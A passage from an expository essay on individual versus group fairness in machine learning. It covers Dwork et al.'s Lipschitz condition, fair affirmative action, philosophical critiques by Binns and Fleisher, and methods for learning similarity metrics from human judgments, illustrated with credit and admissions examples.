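If people in the same cluster are at distance zero and the two clusters are at distance 1, the earthmover distance between S and T is 0.8, because 80 of S's 100 members would have to move from the low cluster to the high one to make S look like T. The lender can produce an equally large gap in outcomes by showing the better advertisement to everyone in the high cluster and nobody in the low one, so that 90% of T and 10% of S see it.

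If the clusters are 0.5 apart, the rule permits a gap of up to 0.4 between the rates for T and S. The lender could show the better advertisement to half the high cluster and none of the low one, giving rates of 45% for T and 5% for S. It could also show it to the whole high cluster and half the low one, giving 95% and 55%.

These two policies have the same gap but very different ratios. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2026) describes the 80% rule, by which some institutions require one group's rate to be at least 80% of another's. Under total variation, no positive distance between the clusters is small enough to guarantee this. At a distance of 0.1, for example, the lender can give the high cluster a 10% chance and the low cluster none, so T's rate is 9% and S's is 1%. At the same distance, the ratio version of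 D keeps S's rate at 92% or more of T's.

Requiring parity on top of the Lipschitz condition doesn't work well in this example, because the lender must then treat all 1,000 people identically, whatever it knows about their ability to repay. S's rate is 0.9 times the low cluster's chance plus 0.1 times the high cluster's, while T's rate is 0.1 times the low cluster's chance plus 0.9 times the high cluster's. The two rates are equal only if both clusters have the same chance.

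Leaving parity out is also risky. A lender hostile to S could replace the ordinary advertisement shown to the low cluster with an offensive message, which would drive away 90 of the 100 members of S but only 90 of the 900 members of T. The Lipschitz condition allows this because everyone in the low cluster gets the same message and the high cluster is far away.

### Fair affirmative action

For groups this different, Dwork and colleagues propose keeping parity and dropping the Lipschitz condition between S and T, but still enforcing it within each group. They call this fair affirmative action and say it makes particular sense when distances between members of different groups are less reliable than distances within a group. The method has three steps.

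1. Move S onto T at the least cost. Each member of S gets a probability distribution over the members of T. Together these distributions must cover T evenly, similar members of S must get similar distributions, and the average distance moved must be as small as possible.
2. Reweight the loss. Each member y of T takes on the losses of the people in S matched to them, so the lender's loss from giving y outcome a becomes L(y, a) plus the sum, over everyone x in S, of μx(y) · L(x, a). Here μx(y) is the chance that step 1 matches x with y.
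3. Solve the linear program on T alone, using the new loss. Each member of S then gets the average treatment of the people in T they were matched to.

In the credit example with the clusters at distance 1, suppose the lender loses 1 for every low scorer who sees the better advertisement and 1 for every high scorer who doesn't. In step 1, the ten high scorers in S move to high scorers in T at distance 0. Each of the 90 low scorers in S goes to a low scorer in T with probability 1/9 and to a high scorer with probability 8/9. The average distance moved is 0.8. In step 2, each member of T takes on an extra ninth of a person. This isn't enough to change the lender's preferences in step 3, so the lender shows the better advertisement to every high scorer in T and to no low scorer in T.

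| | High scorers' chance of the better advertisement | Low scorers' chance | Group's overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 100% | 89% | 90% |
| T | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Parity holds because S, once spread evenly over T, receives on average what T receives. The method can also allow a small bias ε, in which case the gap between the groups is at most ε. The Lipschitz condition holds within T because the linear program enforces it there. It holds within S because step 1 gives similar people similar distributions, and further processing can't make those distributions less similar.

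Between the groups, the condition holds only on average. A member of S is treated like the people they were matched to, so their treatment can break the limit by at most the distance they moved. Averaged over S, the worst violation is therefore no more than the average distance moved. In the example, a low scorer in S has an 89% chance and a low scorer in T has none, although the distance between them is zero. The high scorers in S cause no violation, so the average violation is 0.8, which equals the average distance moved. The 90 low scorers in T have the strongest grounds for complaint. Scores also matter much less within S, where the chances of high and low scorers differ by only 11 percentage points, than within T.

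A simpler method would drop the condition between the groups and require only parity and fairness within each group. But a hostile lender could then show the better advertisement to all 90 low scorers in S and none of its ten high scorers. S's rate would be 90%, the same as T's, and the fairness condition within S would hold because the clusters are at distance 1. This would be a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moving S onto T with the least total distance prevents it by matching the high scorers in S with high scorers in T.

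In one variation that Dwork and colleagues describe, the data owner skips the reweighting, which leaves the vendor no say over how S is treated. This suits a vendor that knows little about S, or one with a special legal status because it discriminated against S in the past. Another variation changes the metric. If unequal access to schooling has held back S, the strongest members of S may be comparable to the strongest members of T, even when their records differ. The task is then to find the metric closest to the old one that makes the earthmover distance between S and T small. Dwork and colleagues expect several separate protected groups to be manageable, but leave overlapping groups for future work.

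### Whether the two kinds of fairness conflict

Many researchers have concluded that a decision-maker must trade individual fairness against group fairness. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, disagrees. In his view, the real disagreement is about why groups differ, and each explanation has both an individual measure and a group measure to match it:

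| Why the groups differ | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Distances based on the raw records | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Distances adjusted for group membership | Statistical parity |

Equal calibration requires predictions to be equally reliable for each group. If a lender estimates that some men and some women have a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% of those men and 70% of those women should repay.

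Binns imagines a college whose admissions panel decides that adversity lowers one group's scores on the SAT, a standardised admissions test, by 100 points on average. The panel could adopt statistical parity, or it could use a metric that treats a score of 1500 from that group as equal to 1600 from the other. In his other example, a bank finds that women have worse repayment records partly because its clerks gave men more time to pay. Under either parity or an adjusted metric, some men will lose loans to women whose raw records are worse. Individual fairness would prevent this only if its metric used the raw records, which the bank has already decided are misleading.

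On this account, two measures conflict when they rest on different explanations, even if both are group measures. An example is the conflict between equal calibration and equal false positive rates, the two requirements at the centre of the COMPAS dispute.

Binns makes a good case that the two kinds of fairness can share the same principles. But his solution changes the metric, as Dwork and colleagues had suggested, and under the earthmover theorem a large distance between the groups still permits a large gap in outcomes once a regulator has fixed a metric. Disparities may also have mixed causes. If the average gap between two groups is 100 points and the panel attributes 60 of them to adversity, the adjusted metric still leaves the groups 40 points apart. Binns acknowledges that it is hard, both empirically and politically, to establish how much of a gap is due to circumstance.

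Binns also questions whether individual fairness is truly individual. Judging people entirely on their own circumstances would mean considering facts that no model records, whereas an individually fair model gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features. He therefore regards it as a form of generalisation about very small groups. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues instead focus on the evidence needed to show a violation. They propose that a finite amount should be enough for any individual notion of fairness. The Lipschitz condition fits, since a violation can be proved using two people and their chances of each outcome.

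Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, agrees with Binns that the metric already contains moral judgments, but concludes that individual fairness shouldn't be used alone. He compares two universities. One trains its system on past decisions that favoured white applicants, and race predicts success because Black students face racism on campus and in the job market. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores, so that a Black applicant's 1250 counts as similar to a white applicant's 1400. Each can satisfy the Lipschitz condition under a metric that takes race into account. Fleisher recommends also checking group statistics, because they can reveal bias that the metric may have inherited and that shows up only in aggregate.

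The main formal case for a conflict comes from Xu and Strohmer, who look for the smallest adjustment to a model's predictions that achieves parity. Suppose a college predicts students' grades, and women's predictions are 0.4 grade points higher than men's at every percentile. The best adjustment raises every man's prediction by 0.2 and lowers every woman's by 0.2. A man and a woman who both had predictions of 3.2 now have 3.4 and 3.0. The distance between them was zero, so this breaks the Lipschitz condition even if the metric is multiplied by a large constant. Xu and Strohmer proved that the same happens whenever the original predictions violate parity, and that closing only part of the gap doesn't avoid it. Adding the same random noise to everyone's prediction doesn't help either.

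A looser version of individual fairness, which requires only that people closer than ε get outcomes within δ of each other, can be compatible with parity. Xu and Strohmer showed that the best adjustment satisfies this version if no prediction moves by more than (δ − ε)/2. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.5, the college can make the full adjustment of 0.2. With δ at 0.3, predictions can move by only 0.1 under this condition, which halves the gap between men and women.

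Xu and Strohmer treat the original predictions as the true measure of how similar students are, so their result doesn't refute Binns. They say that the best adjustment also treats similar people similarly, if similarity means having the same rank within one's own group. The college therefore has to decide whether a woman at the 60th percentile of women is comparable to a man at the 60th percentile of men, or to a man with the same prediction.

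Xu and Strohmer proved only that the most accurate way of reaching parity always breaks the condition. A less accurate way may satisfy it. If two groups differ in income but have the same mix of repayment records, a lender that looks only at repayment records can meet both requirements, though it loses whatever income would have added to its predictions of who will repay. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, a survey by Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), cites the result for the broader claim that the two kinds of fairness can't both hold except in trivial cases.

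How much a lender gives up in practice depends on how the groups differ. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes an experiment by Zhou on Adult, a census dataset, using a method that alters the data to bring groups closer to parity. Individual and group fairness were hard to achieve together when the groups were very different, especially when they differed in the averages of their attributes rather than their spread.

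Benítez-Peña and colleagues found 16 works that address both individual and group fairness, most of which propose a method for balancing them. The methods were tested mostly on Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset, so they may behave differently on other kinds of data. Many let the user choose how much weight to give each kind of fairness, but the survey found little guidance on choosing it.

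## Why a similarity measure is hard to define

The examples so far have assumed that the distances between people are given. Dwork and colleagues assume this too, and they call access to the metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Ideally, the metric captures how similar two people truly are for the task. Where nobody knows this, they accept the best approximation that society can agree on, an idea they take from the political philosopher John Rawls. They expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply the metric and the public to debate it.

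Dwork and colleagues argue that organisations already use metrics, often without spelling them out. A lender has credit scores, a college combines grades with test results, and an advertiser assumes that people who buy one product in one postcode resemble people who buy another product elsewhere. They want such metrics made public. But a credit score places everyone on a single scale from worse to better, while a metric for job candidates has to combine many attributes, and two candidates can be far apart without either being better.

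Dwork et al. also suggest that machine learning could supply distances between members of the same group, but that comparing people from different groups may take human insight and knowledge of the field. One way to compare across groups is to build a metric for the majority first, then place each minority member at the position of the majority member they most resemble. People would still have to make the hardest comparisons, which are the ones where discrimination would show up.

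### How rarely anyone uses one

For group fairness, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal laws against discrimination at work, advocates a numerical standard, the 80% rule (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, 2016). For individual fairness, researchers were still describing the similarity metric as missing in 2026. According to *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026), the missing metric has slowed the adoption of individual fairness, even in personalised medicine, where the idea seems a natural fit. Benítez-Peña and colleagues also report that individual fairness is underrepresented in real deployments.

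The best counts of how often individual fairness is used come from medicine. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) examined 467 papers, of which 435 (93.1%) used group fairness and 20 (4.3%) used individual fairness. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* lists 63 fairness metrics, only two of them individual. Every study in another review, *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, assessed group fairness. The review attributes this to group measures being better established, easier to interpret and a better fit with regulation.

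Anderson and Visweswaran, in *Algorithmic individual fairness and healthcare*, searched four databases for work on individual fairness published between January 2013 and November 2024 and kept 32 papers, six of them about healthcare. That is surely an undercount, since their searches depended on a few fixed phrases. Ten of the 32 papers compared each person with a counterfactual version of the same person, who differs in race or sex and in whatever follows from that. This avoids measuring how similar two real people are, but it requires a model of what race or sex causes.

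All these figures describe research, mostly in one field. A company could be using a private metric that would not appear in any review, though it would lack the public scrutiny that Dwork and colleagues had in mind.

Similarity measures exist for other purposes. *Prediction of Oswestry Disability Index and Numeric Rating Scale scores* describes a model for patients considering lower back surgery. Computer scientists and surgeons built a measure that adds up the weighted differences between two patients' records, and the model uses it to find the 50 earlier patients most like the new one. The new patient can then see how those 50 fared. Patients had earlier cases about equally close to them across groups defined by age, education, native language and sex. But the model needs only a ranking of who is most similar, while the Lipschitz condition needs an actual distance for every pair.

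### Nobody can state exact distances

A loan officer may be confident that two applicants are alike and that a third is different, but she is unlikely to know whether the first two are 0.03 or 0.08 apart. Under the total variation version of the rule, their chances of a loan may differ by up to 3 percentage points in the first case and up to 8 in the second.

Even confident judgments about who is similar don't determine numerical distances. If someone says that A is more like B than like C, the distances from A to B and from A to C could be 0.1 and 0.2, or 0.3 and 0.9, and the second pair permits far more unequal treatment than the first. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness* calls translating notions of similarity into a distance an ill-posed mathematical question unless someone adds further context. Experts could supply distances directly, but the paper describes this as unrealistic for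 a whole population.

People may also resist judging how similar two individuals are. Anderson and Visweswaran describe a study by Cheng and colleagues, who interviewed twelve people about systems that predict child maltreatment. Many were sceptical of individual fairness, and one remarked, "I think it's tricky to compare things this way." More of them favoured group fairness, but they disagreed about which group measure to use, so similarity isn't the only thing that is hard to agree on. Researchers have since tried asking people easier questions and working out the distances from the answers.

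Whoever chooses the similarity measure has a lot of power. Räz argues that individual fairness is a very weak requirement for some choices of features and metric. In the extreme case, if the metric puts every two people at distance 1, a lender can do whatever it likes and still comply.

### The same feature can mean different things

Even a precise metric can be wrong if it applies the same standard to everyone. Liu and colleagues give an example from liver transplantation. Doctors rank patients for a transplant partly by the MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which uses creatinine, a substance in the blood that rises when the kidneys fail. Women typically have less creatinine than men, but the score uses the same reference standard for both sexes, so it underestimates kidney problems in women and lowers their chances of getting a liver. A metric based on raw creatinine would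 assign a distance of zero to a woman and a man with the same reading, although the woman is probably sicker.

Citation counts raise the same problem. Suppose a grant panel compares a mathematician who has 200 citations with a cell biologist who has 1,000. If biologists typically collect five times as many citations as mathematicians, the two may be equally distinguished, while a biologist with 200 citations would be much less distinguished.

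Money can also change what a test score means. Suppose two students have equal ability, and their SAT scores vary by chance between sittings with a standard deviation of 30 points. One family pays for a single sitting, while the other pays for three and reports the best score, which will be about 25 points higher on average. A college that doesn't know how many times each student took the test can't correct for this.

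One remedy is to compare people by their rank within their own field or group. Lahoti and colleagues later used such ranks to link pairs of people in their fairness graph. The panel would then treat the top tenth of mathematicians as similar to the top tenth of biologists. This works if the two fields are equally strong, but it hides the difference if one attracts better researchers.

### The record and the quality behind it

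Friedler and colleagues gave this kind of problem a formal description. They distinguish the qualities on which a decision should rest, which they call the construct space, from the records that stand in for those qualities, which they call the observed space. Decisions form a third space. Some of their examples are:

| Decision | Quality that matters | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| College admission | Success in high school | Grade point average |
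| Parole | Aversion to risk | Age |
| Parole | Propensity to commit crime | Family history of crime |
| Hiring | Knowledge of the job | Years of experience |

Grit, the ability to persevere, may predict success in college, but admissions officers can't see it. They could ask applicants to rate their own grit in a survey, but a self-rating isn't the same thing as grit.

Individual fairness works well if the recorded distance between every pair of people is close to the true one, an assumption Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get." If no recorded distance is off by more than 0.05, a lender that applies the Lipschitz condition to its records can exceed the true limit for any pair by at most 0.05.

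The alternative is what they call structural bias, in which the records distort comparisons between groups more than comparisons within them. They cite research finding that the SAT's verbal questions function differently for African American students, so the scores may not be a valid measure of their ability. If a test understates one group's ability by 100 points, two equally able students from different groups appear 100 points apart, and the Lipschitz condition lets a college treat them differently. When two students from different groups have identical scores, the condition requires the college to treat them alike, although one is abler. Comparisons within each group remain correct, so they don't reveal the error.

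Friedler and colleagues conclude that no method can guarantee fairness under structural bias. A college that suspects structural bias can instead assume that all groups have nearly the same mix of true ability, which makes group fairness the appropriate aim. The researchers point out that this assumption can be a factual belief or a policy. A college might think that groups differ at 18 because of their schools and still decide not to hold the difference against anyone.

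The college also has to decide at what point in applicants' lives to compare them. If it wants students who have achieved a lot by the time they apply, someone from a poor school and someone from an excellent one may be far apart. If it wants to reward the potential students were born with, the same two people may be at distance zero. The college couldn't settle which aim to choose by collecting better data on what applicants have achieved at 18.

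Friedler and colleagues place Dwork's framework among those that assume faithful records, arguing that nobody can know the true distances otherwise. This seems too strong. They allow an exception when someone already knows how the records distort the truth. Dwork and colleagues explicitly permit adjusted metrics, citing colleges that add points to the SAT scores of students from disadvantaged groups, and they note that an auditor can test a classifier against information that the classifier is not given. A regulator with an independent estimate of the distortion could therefore build it into the metric. Such an estimate is hard to find, because nobody can observe the quality that would reveal the distortion.

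### Treating everyone equally badly

Fleisher makes the most systematic case against defining fairness as individual fairness. He objects that treating similar people similarly isn't enough to make a decision fair, even with a perfect metric; that a metric learned from people can absorb their biases; that any metric presupposes moral judgments; and that some values can't be measured on one scale.

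Fleisher's first example is a college that rejects every applicant, which satisfies the condition just as a lender that refuses everyone does. His other example is a tool that estimates defendants' risk of reoffending. Its makers raise everyone's score by the same large amount, so scores of 20% and 30% might become 50% and 60%. The gap is still 10 points, so the tool is as individually fair as before, even though both scores are now far too high.

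Dwork and colleagues rely on the vendor's interests to rule out the silly cases. This works for the college, which needs students, but it is less reliable for the risk tool. A court may prefer scores that are too high, because a released defendant who commits a crime attracts attention, while a detained one who would have stayed out of trouble doesn't. An accuracy check would reveal the change, since only about 30% of the people scored at 60% would reoffend. But that check is an additional requirement, so the objection succeeds, and similar treatment is at best one condition of fairness among several.

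Treating like cases alike may not even be necessary for fairness. Fleisher cites Johnson and Jordan, who argue that a strict version of the rule would forbid useful sharp cut-offs such as a minimum driving age. A regulator could allow the cut-off by setting the distance between people on either side of it to 1, but hardly anyone believes that a person changes that much on one birthday. The cut-off is used because it is simple to apply, which has little to do with similarity.

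### Biased judges

If nobody can write the metric down, researchers can try to learn it from human judgments. Those who favour this approach hope that people recognise unfairness when they see it and that individual judges' errors will cancel out.

Averaging many people's estimates of similarity reduces random errors but not shared ones. Suppose a hundred recruiters each estimate the distance between a Black candidate and an equally good white candidate, which should be zero. Each estimate is off by a random amount of around 0.1, and the recruiters also tend to see the Black candidate as 0.05 further away than she is. Averaging the estimates shrinks the random error to about 0.01 but leaves the shared error at 0.05. Fleisher points to decades of psychological research on systematic biases, many of which people don't know they have. A metric built from such biased estimates would permit discrimination.

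Checking group statistics, as Fleisher recommends, would help, but a gap in hiring rates doesn't show whether the metric is biased or the groups differ in some way that matters for the job. The people who would have to decide are subject to the same biases. Fleisher grants that moral philosophy has the same difficulty, since it also relies on intuitions about cases. Philosophers respond by testing their intuitions against general principles and revising whichever seems weaker. The makers of a metric could do something similar, for instance by asking recruiters whether they would still accept the distance they gave between two candidates if the candidates swapped races.

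This objection is a reason to inspect a learned metric before using it, but it doesn't show that learning one is hopeless. A regulator who writes a metric by hand may have the same biases as the recruiters.

### Moral judgments inside the metric

Fleisher's third objection starts from the two universities described earlier, one that penalises Black applicants and one that adds points to their test scores. Most people would see a moral difference between them, but the Lipschitz condition can allow both. So someone has to decide beforehand which differences between people justify treating them differently.

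Philosophers call this the problem of emptiness. "Treat like cases alike" gives little guidance to a judge when the dispute is about whether two cases are alike. The same problem explains why a similarity measure made for another purpose may not work for fairness. Dwork and colleagues suggested that a fairness metric might come from AALIM, an IBM project that helped cardiologists find earlier patients similar to the one they were treating. Fleisher doubts this because the system probably contained no judgment about which differences between patients it is fair to act on.

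This argument is convincing against individual fairness as a definition, because a definition of fairness that needs a fair metric is circular, but it is much weaker against using the rule. Fleisher himself considers the reply that a metric can collect many separate moral judgments, and that people can then use the Lipschitz condition to find decisions that violate them. He calls this promising for tasks where a coherent metric exists.

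Publishing the metric strengthens the reply. The first university's judgment that race should count against Black applicants is hidden in a model trained on old decisions, and nobody has had to defend it. If the university had to publish a metric, it would have to state that two applicants with identical records are some distance apart because one is Black. Applicants, journalists and courts could challenge that number. The second university would have to defend its extra points in the same way, and could lose the argument.

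Cerbone (2021), in *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics*, thinks Dwork and colleagues' notion of individual fairness would be circular without some public process for revising the metric. He draws on an early paper by Rawls, in which people agree on rules knowing that the rules will later apply to them. If everyone subject to an algorithm has agreed to its metric, they have some reason to accept the results.

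Such agreement may be hard to get. Applicants with high test scores would prefer a metric that uses the raw scores, and applicants from poor schools would prefer one that adjusts them. Rawls later addressed this problem by imagining people who choose the rules without knowing their own place in society, but real applicants know theirs. Publishing a metric also helps only if people can understand it. They can easily argue about a rule like "add 150 points", but not about a formula with weights for 300 attributes, even if anyone can download it.

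### Values that share no scale

The last and most technical objection would rule out an accurate metric for some tasks. Fleisher imagines an admissions committee choosing between Bridget and Claire. Both have a grade average of 3.8 and an SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. The committee cares about both community and intellectual achievement, and it can't decide. Then Claire retakes the SAT and gets 1320.

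If the two had been exactly equal before, the 20 extra points should make Claire the better candidate. Yet the committee could reasonably remain undecided between them, even though it would prefer Claire with 1320 to Claire with 1300. Philosophers call this pattern insensitivity to sweetening and take it as a sign that the values involved have no common measure.

Fleisher derives a contradiction from this. Since the committee can't choose between Bridget and either version of Claire, he sets Bridget's distance from each version close to zero, say 0.01. The two versions of Claire must be clearly further apart, say 0.05, because the committee easily prefers one to the other. But they can be at most 0.02 apart under the triangle inequality.

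One response is to drop the triangle inequality, since the Lipschitz condition works without it. The indirect limits through Bridget would still apply, so the college could raise Claire's chance of a place by at most 2 percentage points for her better score. That is restrictive but not absurd. Fleisher replies that any numerical distance, with or without the triangle inequality, still implies a common scale that doesn't exist.

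A better answer is to question the first step, because difficulty in choosing between Bridget and Claire doesn't show that they are similar. They are quite different but hard to rank, and the metric doesn't rank anyone. It could put Bridget 0.3 away from both versions of Claire, and the versions of Claire 0.05 away from each other, which satisfies the triangle inequality. The college could then favour either woman within the 0.3 limit.

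This removes the contradiction, but at a distance of 0.3 the college may give Claire a 65% chance of a place and Bridget 35%, although it has no view about who deserves it more. Anyone who thinks that people with equally good claims should have equal chances will find this too loose. Someone also has to choose 0.3 over 0.1 or 0.5, and so decide how differently the college may treat a record of volunteering and a record of science prizes. Fleisher considers replacing the numbers with a partial ranking of who is similar to whom. This ranking would have to treat Bridget and both versions of Claire as tied, and it would constrain the college less than a metric does.

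## Learning the similarity measure from human judgements

A loan officer may know which of two applicants a third resembles more, even if she can't say whether the two are 0.03 or 0.08 apart. She may also recognise an unfair pair of decisions, or feel sure that two people deserve the same treatment. Researchers have built methods on all three kinds of judgement. These judgements are easier to make than numerical estimates of distance but provide less information, so most of the methods also rely on assumptions about the metric, the judge or both.

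### The Mahalanobis distance

The most common assumption is that the metric is a Mahalanobis distance. An ordinary straight-line distance counts every entry in a person's record equally. A Mahalanobis distance first multiplies each record by a matrix A, which weights and combines the entries, and then takes the straight-line distance between the results:

d(x, y) = ‖Ax − Ay‖

Suppose a lender records repayment history, income and a score for the neighbourhood, all on comparable scales. The matrix doubles repayment history, leaves income alone and multiplies the neighbourhood score by zero. Two applicants who differ by one unit on all three are √(4 + 1 + 0) ≈ 2.24 apart. Two who differ only in neighbourhood score are at distance zero, so the lender must treat them alike.

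Because the matrix can combine entries, this form can express some adjustments for group membership. For example, a college that adds 150 points to one group's test scores is comparing people on a combination of score and group membership. Citation counts from different fields are harder to adjust, because no fixed bonus makes 200 citations in mathematics equal to 1,000 in biology and 20 equal to 100. The grant panel would have to take logarithms of the counts first.

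The squared distance between two records is a weighted sum of products of the differences between their entries, and the weights are the entries of the matrix G = AᵀA. Learning the metric means finding these weights. For records with 20 entries, there are 210 weights to find, or fewer if the judge cares about only a few combinations of entries.

### Which of two people is closer

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, imagines a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded expert who can say how far apart two people are (an exact-distance question) or whether A is closer to B or to C (a triplet question). Ilvento expects triplet questions to be much easier, partly because computer vision researchers already use them successfully, and tries to ask as few exact-distance questions as possible. The metric can have any form as long as it satisfies the triangle inequality.

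The method exploits the fact that understating distances is safe. A lender that keeps within distances that are too short also keeps within the true ones. Suppose the judge picks out one reference person, R, and says that A is 0.2 from R and B is 0.5 from R. By the triangle inequality, A and B must be at least 0.3 apart, so the lender can use 0.3 as their distance. The judge only ever has to compare people with R, in two steps:

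1. The judge answers triplet questions of the form "Is R closer to x or to y?" until everyone is sorted by distance from R.
2. The judge gives the exact distances from R to the nearest and furthest people on the list. If these differ by more than a chosen tolerance, the list splits in half and the judge does the same for each half. Once the two ends of a stretch are within the tolerance, everyone in it gets the same distance.

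With 1,000 applicants and a tolerance of 0.05, the sorting takes about 10,000 triplet answers. The judge then gives about 64 exact distances if the applicants' distances from R are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and about 250 in the worst case. Asking for the exact distance between every pair would take 499,500 answers. For a fixed tolerance, the number of exact distances the judge gives grows only with the logarithm of the number of people.

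The underestimates harm both the lender and the applicants. In the example of the three loan applicants, d(A, B) = 0.1, d(B, C) = 0.2 and d(A, C) = 0.3. If B is the reference person, the estimated distance between A and C is only 0.1. The lender's best rule then gives A a 10% chance of a loan instead of 30% and gives B none, and the lender's expected loss rises from 1.6 to 1.8. If A or C is the reference person, all three distances are correct, because the applicants lie along a line with A and C at its ends.

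Ilvento's remedy is to use several reference people and take the largest estimate for each pair. If at least one reference person is within 0.05 of an applicant, no distance involving that applicant is understated by more than 0.1. Choosing reference people at random works well when most of the population has many close neighbours.

The main results assume a judge who has no explicit biases, never changes her mind and never contradicts herself. If there are several judges, they must all agree. A relaxed version allows limited errors in the numerical distances the judge gives and lets her say that a comparison is too close to decide.

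### Triplets from a judge who makes mistakes

Olson, Deng and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use triplets alone and allow the judge to answer wrongly. They borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking competitors from paired contests, which developers also use to tune AI models on human preferences. When the judge has to say whether person i is closer to j or to k, she names k with probability

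exp(d(i, j)²) / [exp(d(i, j)²) + exp(d(i, k)²)]

If j's squared distance from i is 2 and k's is 0.5, she correctly names k with probability 0.82. Squared distances of 10 and 8.5 would give the same probability, because only the difference between them matters. If j and k are equally far from i, she names each with probability 0.5.

Olson and colleagues assume a Mahalanobis distance that depends on only a few combinations of entries. Their algorithm starts with a rough estimate and then improves it. The rough estimate is called spectral because it comes from eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix stretches without turning. For each person i, an existing algorithm, Rank Centrality, simulates a random walk among the other people that tends to move towards whoever the judge placed further from i. The share of time the walk spends at each person gives that person's distance from i, up to an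 unknown constant. A centring step removes the constants, and solving an eigenvector problem then gives the rough estimate of A.

The second stage is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts A slightly to make the judge's answers more probable. It isn't guaranteed to converge quickly from an arbitrary starting point. Olson and colleagues proved that it converges quickly from a point close enough to the true A, and that with enough people the spectral start is that close.

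After T steps with n people, the error in the learned matrix is at most a constant times

e^(−T) + 1/n

The e^(−T) term comes from stopping the descent early and soon becomes negligible. With 120 people and ten steps, it is 0.00005, while 1/n is 0.008. After that, only adding people lowers the bound, which halves when their number doubles. The bound on the spectral start shrinks with √(1/(n log n)), which is 0.04 for 120 people. The constants are unknown, so these figures show how the terms compare but not how large the errors are.

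The weak point is the number of questions the judge must answer. The theorem assumes that the judge answers a fixed share of all possible triplets, so the number of answers grows with the cube of the number of people. The experiments used 120 people and half of all triplets, or about 840,000 answers. At ten seconds each, a judge would need more than a year of full-time work. The metric had only 57 free parameters, so far fewer answers might be enough, but Olson and colleagues didn't test that.

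A simulated judge, rather than a human, answered all the questions. For each dataset, the researchers drew a random "true" metric with three combinations of 20 entries and had the judge follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The data included artificial records and real ones on employment, credit card defaults, diabetes and crime. After 200 steps of gradient descent, the researchers trained a neural network to be fair under the learned metric and checked whether it was also fair under the true one.

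They measured fairness in two ways. The strict Lipschitz measure is the largest ratio of difference in treatment to distance over all pairs of people. The second measure uses a search that replaces each person with a similar one whom the network handles worse, then takes the average factor by which the network's error rises. An average near 1 means the search found little unfairness.

| Data | Strict measure, learned metric | Strict measure, true metric | Average measure, learned metric | Average measure, true metric |
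|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 7.38 | 6.45 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Credit card default | 2.47 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 1.003 |
| Diabetes | 2.42 | 2.52 | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| Community crime | 6.20 | 5.89 | 1.110 | 1.183 |
| Artificial, correlated entries | 13.62 | 26.14 | 0.999 | 1.002 |

On the average measure, the learned and true metrics agreed to within 0.6% on every dataset except community crime, where they were 6.2% apart. On the strict measure, the gap ranged from about 1% to 160%. For the artificial data in the last row, an auditor using the learned metric would have measured the worst violation at only half its true size. Olson and colleagues explain that the strict measure depends on the single worst pair and divides by the distance between them, so a tiny error about two nearly identical people can change it greatly. That is true, but the Lipschitz condition is supposed to protect every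 such pair. The results also don't include a network trained without the fairness method, so values near 1 don't show how much the learned metric contributed.

Triplets from a judge who never errs can't settle the scale of the distances, because doubling every distance would leave every answer unchanged. Ilvento's exact distances settle it, and in the Bradley-Terry model the judge's mistakes do. Suppose two judges agree completely about who resembles whom, but in some comparison one names the nearer person 82% of the time and the other only 62%. The second judge's squared distances come out a third as large, so the rule would allow less inequality only because she paid less attention. Somebody still has to decide how much difference in treatment one unit of learned distance justifies.

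### Which decisions were unfair

In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018) ask even less of the judge. In each round, a lender sees several applicants, sets each one's chance of a loan and then learns how the chosen applicant turned out. A regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but can't quantify it reviews these chances. He identifies every pair of applicants whose chances violate the Lipschitz condition, but not the size of the violation.

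The lender keeps a guess at the distance between each pair and solves a linear program like that of Dwork and colleagues, using the guesses in place of the true distances. If the regulator flags a pair, the guess was too large. If the regulator doesn't flag a pair whose chances were as far apart as the guess allowed, the guess wasn't too large. If the chances were closer together than that, the lender learns nothing about the pair from the lack of a flag. Gillen and colleagues assume a Mahalanobis distance, so corrections about different pairs all narrow down the same set of weights.

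They proved that the number of violations larger than ε is at most of the order of

k² d² log(d/ε)

where k is the number of applicants per round and d the number of entries in a record. This limit doesn't grow with the number of rounds. The lender's total shortfall, compared with a fair lender that knew everything from the start, grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Four times as many rounds cost only about twice as much, so the average shortfall shrinks towards zero.

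The limit can still be large. With ten applicants per round, five entries and ε at 0.05, the formula gives about 11,500 violations before any constant factor, so the limit is useful only if the lender makes a great many decisions. The regulator must also check all 45 pairs in every round and never miss one. The violations affect real applicants, because the lender learns that a pair of chances was unfair only after setting them.

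The condition applies only within a round, so two identical applicants in different rounds may get different chances. Gillen and colleagues chose this partly so that a lender could improve without being bound by decisions it made before it knew anything about the metric. They also found that if the condition applied across rounds, the violations and the shortfall could not both be kept low.

*Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) removes the assumption about the metric's form. An auditor again flags violations without giving numbers. The total number of violations may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds, so violations become rarer over time.

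### Who is comparable

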